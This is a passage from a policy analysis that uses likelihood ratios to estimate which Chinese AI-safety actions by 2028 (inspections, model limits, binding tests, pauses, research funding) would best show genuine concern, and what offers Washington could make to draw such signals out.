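The table splits each of the six actions into a weak and a strong version, because a rule that requires safety tests has more in common with a research budget than with an order that stops a flagship model. The last column gives the chance that Beijing takes the action by the end of 2028 if Washington makes no special offer. Like the earlier examples, it assumes a 30 percent chance that Beijing is worried. All the percentages are judgements, and a well-informed reader could easily halve or double some of them.

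| Action | Cost to Beijing | Main side benefits | Can outsiders check? | Can Beijing reverse it? | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection, weak:** a visit to a data centre that Beijing picks | Low | Prestige | Only that site | Yes | 15% |
| **Inspection, strong:** inspectors pick among large data centres | High | Few | Yes | Not what inspectors have seen | 6% |
| **Weights, weak:** a leading model blocked abroad only | Medium | Protects know-how | Yes | Yes | 20% |
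| **Weights, strong:** the same model limited in China too | High | Control over companies | Mostly, but not secret state use | Yes | 6% |
| **Testing, weak:** a binding rule that names catastrophic hazards | Low | Control, goodwill | The text, not the enforcement | Yes | 40% |
| **Testing, strong:** a leading model delayed after a published failure | High | Control, customers' trust | Yes, if the weights are public | Yes, but not the lost months | 5% |
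| **Disclosure, weak:** a policy on human control of weapons | Low | Prestige | The text, not the practice | Yes | 30% |
| **Disclosure, strong:** a detailed report of a failure no foreigner had noticed | Medium to high | Some goodwill | Partly, by looking for the same fault | No | 8% |
| **Research, weak:** $2 billion a year for "AI safety" | Low | Better products, prestige | Partly | Yes | 25% |
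| **Research, strong:** the same, aimed at catastrophic risks, with a fifth of leading developers' training compute and freedom to publish and travel | High | Better products | Partly, through papers and visits | Mostly | 4% |
| **Restraint, weak:** a formal ban on unsupervised self-improvement | Low | Control | The text, not the practice | Yes | 25% |
| **Restraint, strong:** a leading model paused at a stated capability | Very high | Few | Partly | Yes, but not the lost months | 5% |

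An action that Beijing can reverse may still be good evidence of concern. If it pauses a model for six months and then resumes, it can't recover the lost time, so the delay is a sunk cost in CSET's terms.

Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift on open weights might be imminent. The draft export rules of October were a shift, but they would still let companies publish weights almost automatically. A block therefore looks possible but not likely.

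The low figure for a pause reflects attitudes in China as well as the cost. Sheehan and Zhuang found that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, were sceptical of calls for a slowdown but did not reject them. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence, so they may see little reason to stop. The State Council's AI Plus plan also works against a pause. Lee notes that it aims for more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030.

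### How telling the strong versions would be

The next table gives estimates of how likely each kind of government would be to take the strong actions by the end of 2028. Some earlier estimates had no deadline. A two-year limit makes those actions less likely from both kinds of government, so the ratios stay about the same.

| Strong version | Worried government | Positioning government | Likelihood ratio | Confidence if it happens | Confidence if it doesn't |
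|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model limited at home and abroad | 15% | 1.5% | 10 | 81% | 27% |
| Model paused at a stated capability | 13% | 1.3% | 10 | 81% | 27% |
| Model delayed after a published failure | 12% | 1.4% | 8.6 | 79% | 28% |
| Unnoticed failure reported in detail | 20% | 2.4% | 8.3 | 78% | 26% |
| Inspectors pick the data centres | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 76% | 27% |
| Research with compute and freedom to publish | 9% | 1.2% | 7.5 | 76% | 28% |

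A domestic limit gets a high ratio because a government that wants only to keep technology from foreigners has no reason to deny it to Chinese companies. A pause gets the same ratio because it would let American companies gain ground without restraining any of them. The accident report would embarrass Beijing by revealing something it could have hidden, and its row is based on an 80 percent chance that such a failure occurs. Inspectors who choose their own sites might find restricted chips, which a government that was only positioning itself would want to avoid. The research programme would take scarce chips away from products and let scientists publish results that embarrass the state.

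The earlier ratio of 4 for the delayed model assumed that a testing rule was in force and that officials had already published the failure. Suppose a worried government has a 50 percent chance of adopting such a rule, a 30 percent chance of then publishing a leading model's failure, and an 80 percent chance of delaying the model after that. The whole sequence has a probability of 12 percent. For a positioning government, the figures might be 35, 20 and 20 percent, which gives 1.4 percent for the sequence. The combined ratio is about 8.6, the product of the ratios for the three steps (1.43, 1.5 and 4).

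The differences between the six ratios are smaller than the uncertainty in any one of them. If a positioning government would admit inspectors 1 percent of the time instead of 2, inspection would move from joint last to first, with a ratio of 15. The gap between the weak and strong versions is much more robust. The weak versions have ratios of only about 1.2 to 1.8, so even the best of them is far weaker evidence than the worst strong version.

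### If nothing happens

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 governments in Beijing's position, 300 are worried and 700 are positioning themselves. If 15 percent of the worried governments and 2 percent of the positioning ones admit inspectors, then 45 worried governments and 14 positioning ones do so. An observer who sees a government admit inspectors should therefore be 76 percent confident (45/59) that it is worried.

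The other 941 governments keep the inspectors out, and 255 of them are worried. That is 27 percent, only 3 points below the starting figure. Citing China's closed data centres as proof of indifference is therefore a much bigger mistake than ignoring them completely.

The absence of several actions would be stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the six strong actions were independent, a worried government would have about a 40 percent chance of taking none of them by the end of 2028, and a positioning government about a 91 percent chance. Seeing none of them would then lower confidence that the government is worried from 30 percent to 16 percent. But a bold government would probably take several and a timid one none, so the chance that a worried government takes none is higher than 40 percent. If that chance were 55 percent, and 92 percent for a positioning government, confidence would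 fall only to about 20 percent.

### Two actions with the same side benefit

Dependence also matters when Beijing does act. Suppose regulators delay a leading model without giving a reason, and Beijing later adopts a formal ban on unsupervised self-improvement. The earlier estimates were 40 against 25 percent for the delay and 35 against 20 percent for the ban, so the ratios are 1.6 and 1.75. Multiplying them gives 2.8, which would raise confidence from 30 percent to 55 percent.

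That is too high, because both actions give the state more control over AI companies. A positioning government that has already delayed a model probably values such control, so its chance of adopting the ban might rise from 20 percent to 50. A worried government's chance also rises after a delay, perhaps from 35 percent to 55. The ratio for the ban is then 55/50, or 1.1. The delay raises confidence to 41 percent, and the ban adds only 2 points, bringing it to 43.

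Multiplying the figures for the three steps towards a delayed model was valid because each figure already took the earlier steps into account. But the ratio of 1.75 is for a ban considered alone, so it no longer applies once the delay has happened.

Observers learn more from two actions if they have different side benefits. CSET points out that signals sent together can complement or contradict one another. Enforcing tests could help Beijing control companies, but reporting a hidden accident to Washington would not. If Beijing did both, a desire for control would not explain both actions, though a wish for prestige might still be part of the explanation.

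### The order, and what would change it

Based on the figures above, limiting a model at home and pausing a model tie for first. The delay after a published failure comes next, then the accident report, with inspection and research last. The order depends mostly on how much Beijing values control over AI companies.

If that motive is stronger than assumed, and positioning governments would limit a model at home or enforce a test twice as often, the ratios for those actions fall to 5 and 4.3. They then rank last, while the pause stays first and the accident report moves up to second. If positioning governments would take those actions only half as often, the ratios rise to 20 and 17, and they lead the list. Beijing's punishment of the ride-hailing company Didi suggests that it values control highly, which is a good reason to trust the pause and the accident report somewhat more.

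Other side benefits could lower the ratios for the research programme and inspection. If better products would make a positioning government twice as willing to fund the research on these terms, the programme's ratio would fall to 3.8. The ratio for inspection would fall if Beijing expected a reward, such as looser chip controls, for letting inspectors in.

### Actions that are fairly telling and fairly likely

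The strong versions are so unlikely that an observer who waits for them will probably learn little by 2028. A more useful measure multiplies the chance of an action by the rise in confidence it would cause. For inspectors who pick their own sites, that is 6 percent times 46 points, or an average gain of 2.7 points. The chance that China doesn't take the action brings an average loss of the same size, so a larger figure means the observer expects to learn more whether or not China acts.

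The next table applies this measure to some intermediate actions. The last two rows apply only if Washington makes the offer.

| Action | Chance by end of 2028 | Confidence if it happens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors pick the data centres | 6% | 76% | 2.7 |
| The army explains how it enforces human control | 12% | 52% | 2.5 |
| Binding tests for catastrophic hazards, results secret or not | 40% | 38% | 3.2 |
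| Large grants for work on loss of control and biological misuse | 18% | 50% | 3.6 |
| Binding tests, with results published before launch | 19% | 56% | 4.8 |
| China accepts a mutual, inspected declaration of chips | 33% | 46% | 5.3 |
| China accepts neutral tests of both countries' models | 37% | 53% | 8.4 |

Among the actions China could take alone, binding tests with published results rank highest. The estimate assumes a 35 percent chance that a worried government would adopt them and a 12 percent chance that a government merely positioning itself would, since it would rather keep failures secret. Such tests would also meet most of the requirements set out by Sheehan and the LessWrong essay. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted in July that stricter testing before release would follow Xi's speech, though the benchmark Chen described that month was aimed at data leaks and hallucinations.

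Large grants for research on loss of control and biological misuse come second. Observers would learn less about Beijing from them than from the published tests, but the grants would upset fewer companies.

### What Washington could offer

The last two rows have the highest scores because an offer makes a worried government more willing to act. By the earlier estimates, such a government would accept a mutual, inspected declaration half the time, but would admit inspectors unilaterally only 15 percent of the time. A positioning government would also accept more often, so the likelihood ratio falls from 7.5 to 2. Observers would still expect to learn about twice as much, mainly because they could now learn from a Chinese refusal.

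The neutral tests proposed earlier, which would cover both countries' models and withhold the findings from sanctions officials, look even better. If a worried government would accept them with 65 percent probability, and a government that was only positioning would accept them with 25 percent probability, acceptance would raise confidence that China's government is worried from 30 percent to 53 percent.

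Chinese experts should have a say in the tests. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards, so it could plausibly reject a test written in Washington for that reason alone. Xiao adds that both governments should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Washington would give up little by holding off, and doing so would remove a convenient excuse.

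Some of the preparatory work has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers to examine how governments could turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. One such claim is "this model cannot complete a given network attack in 29 attempts", whereas "AI must stay under human control" is too broad to check. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that some methods are more mature than others. If neutral tests of finished models worked, the two governments could move on to declaring chips, and later to letting inspectors choose which data centres to visit.

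Washington could also try to force a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Such a deal might make the world safer, which is Salib's aim, but China's signature would be poor evidence of concern, because a government that was only positioning itself would also sign to protect its trade.

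Rewards have the same drawback. Suppose Washington offered looser chip controls if China accepted neutral tests, and this raised the chance of acceptance to 85 percent for a worried government and 70 percent for a positioning one. Acceptance would then raise confidence that the government is worried only from 30 percent to 34 percent. A better offer would give China only the same tests, access to results and protection from misuse of the findings that American companies get.
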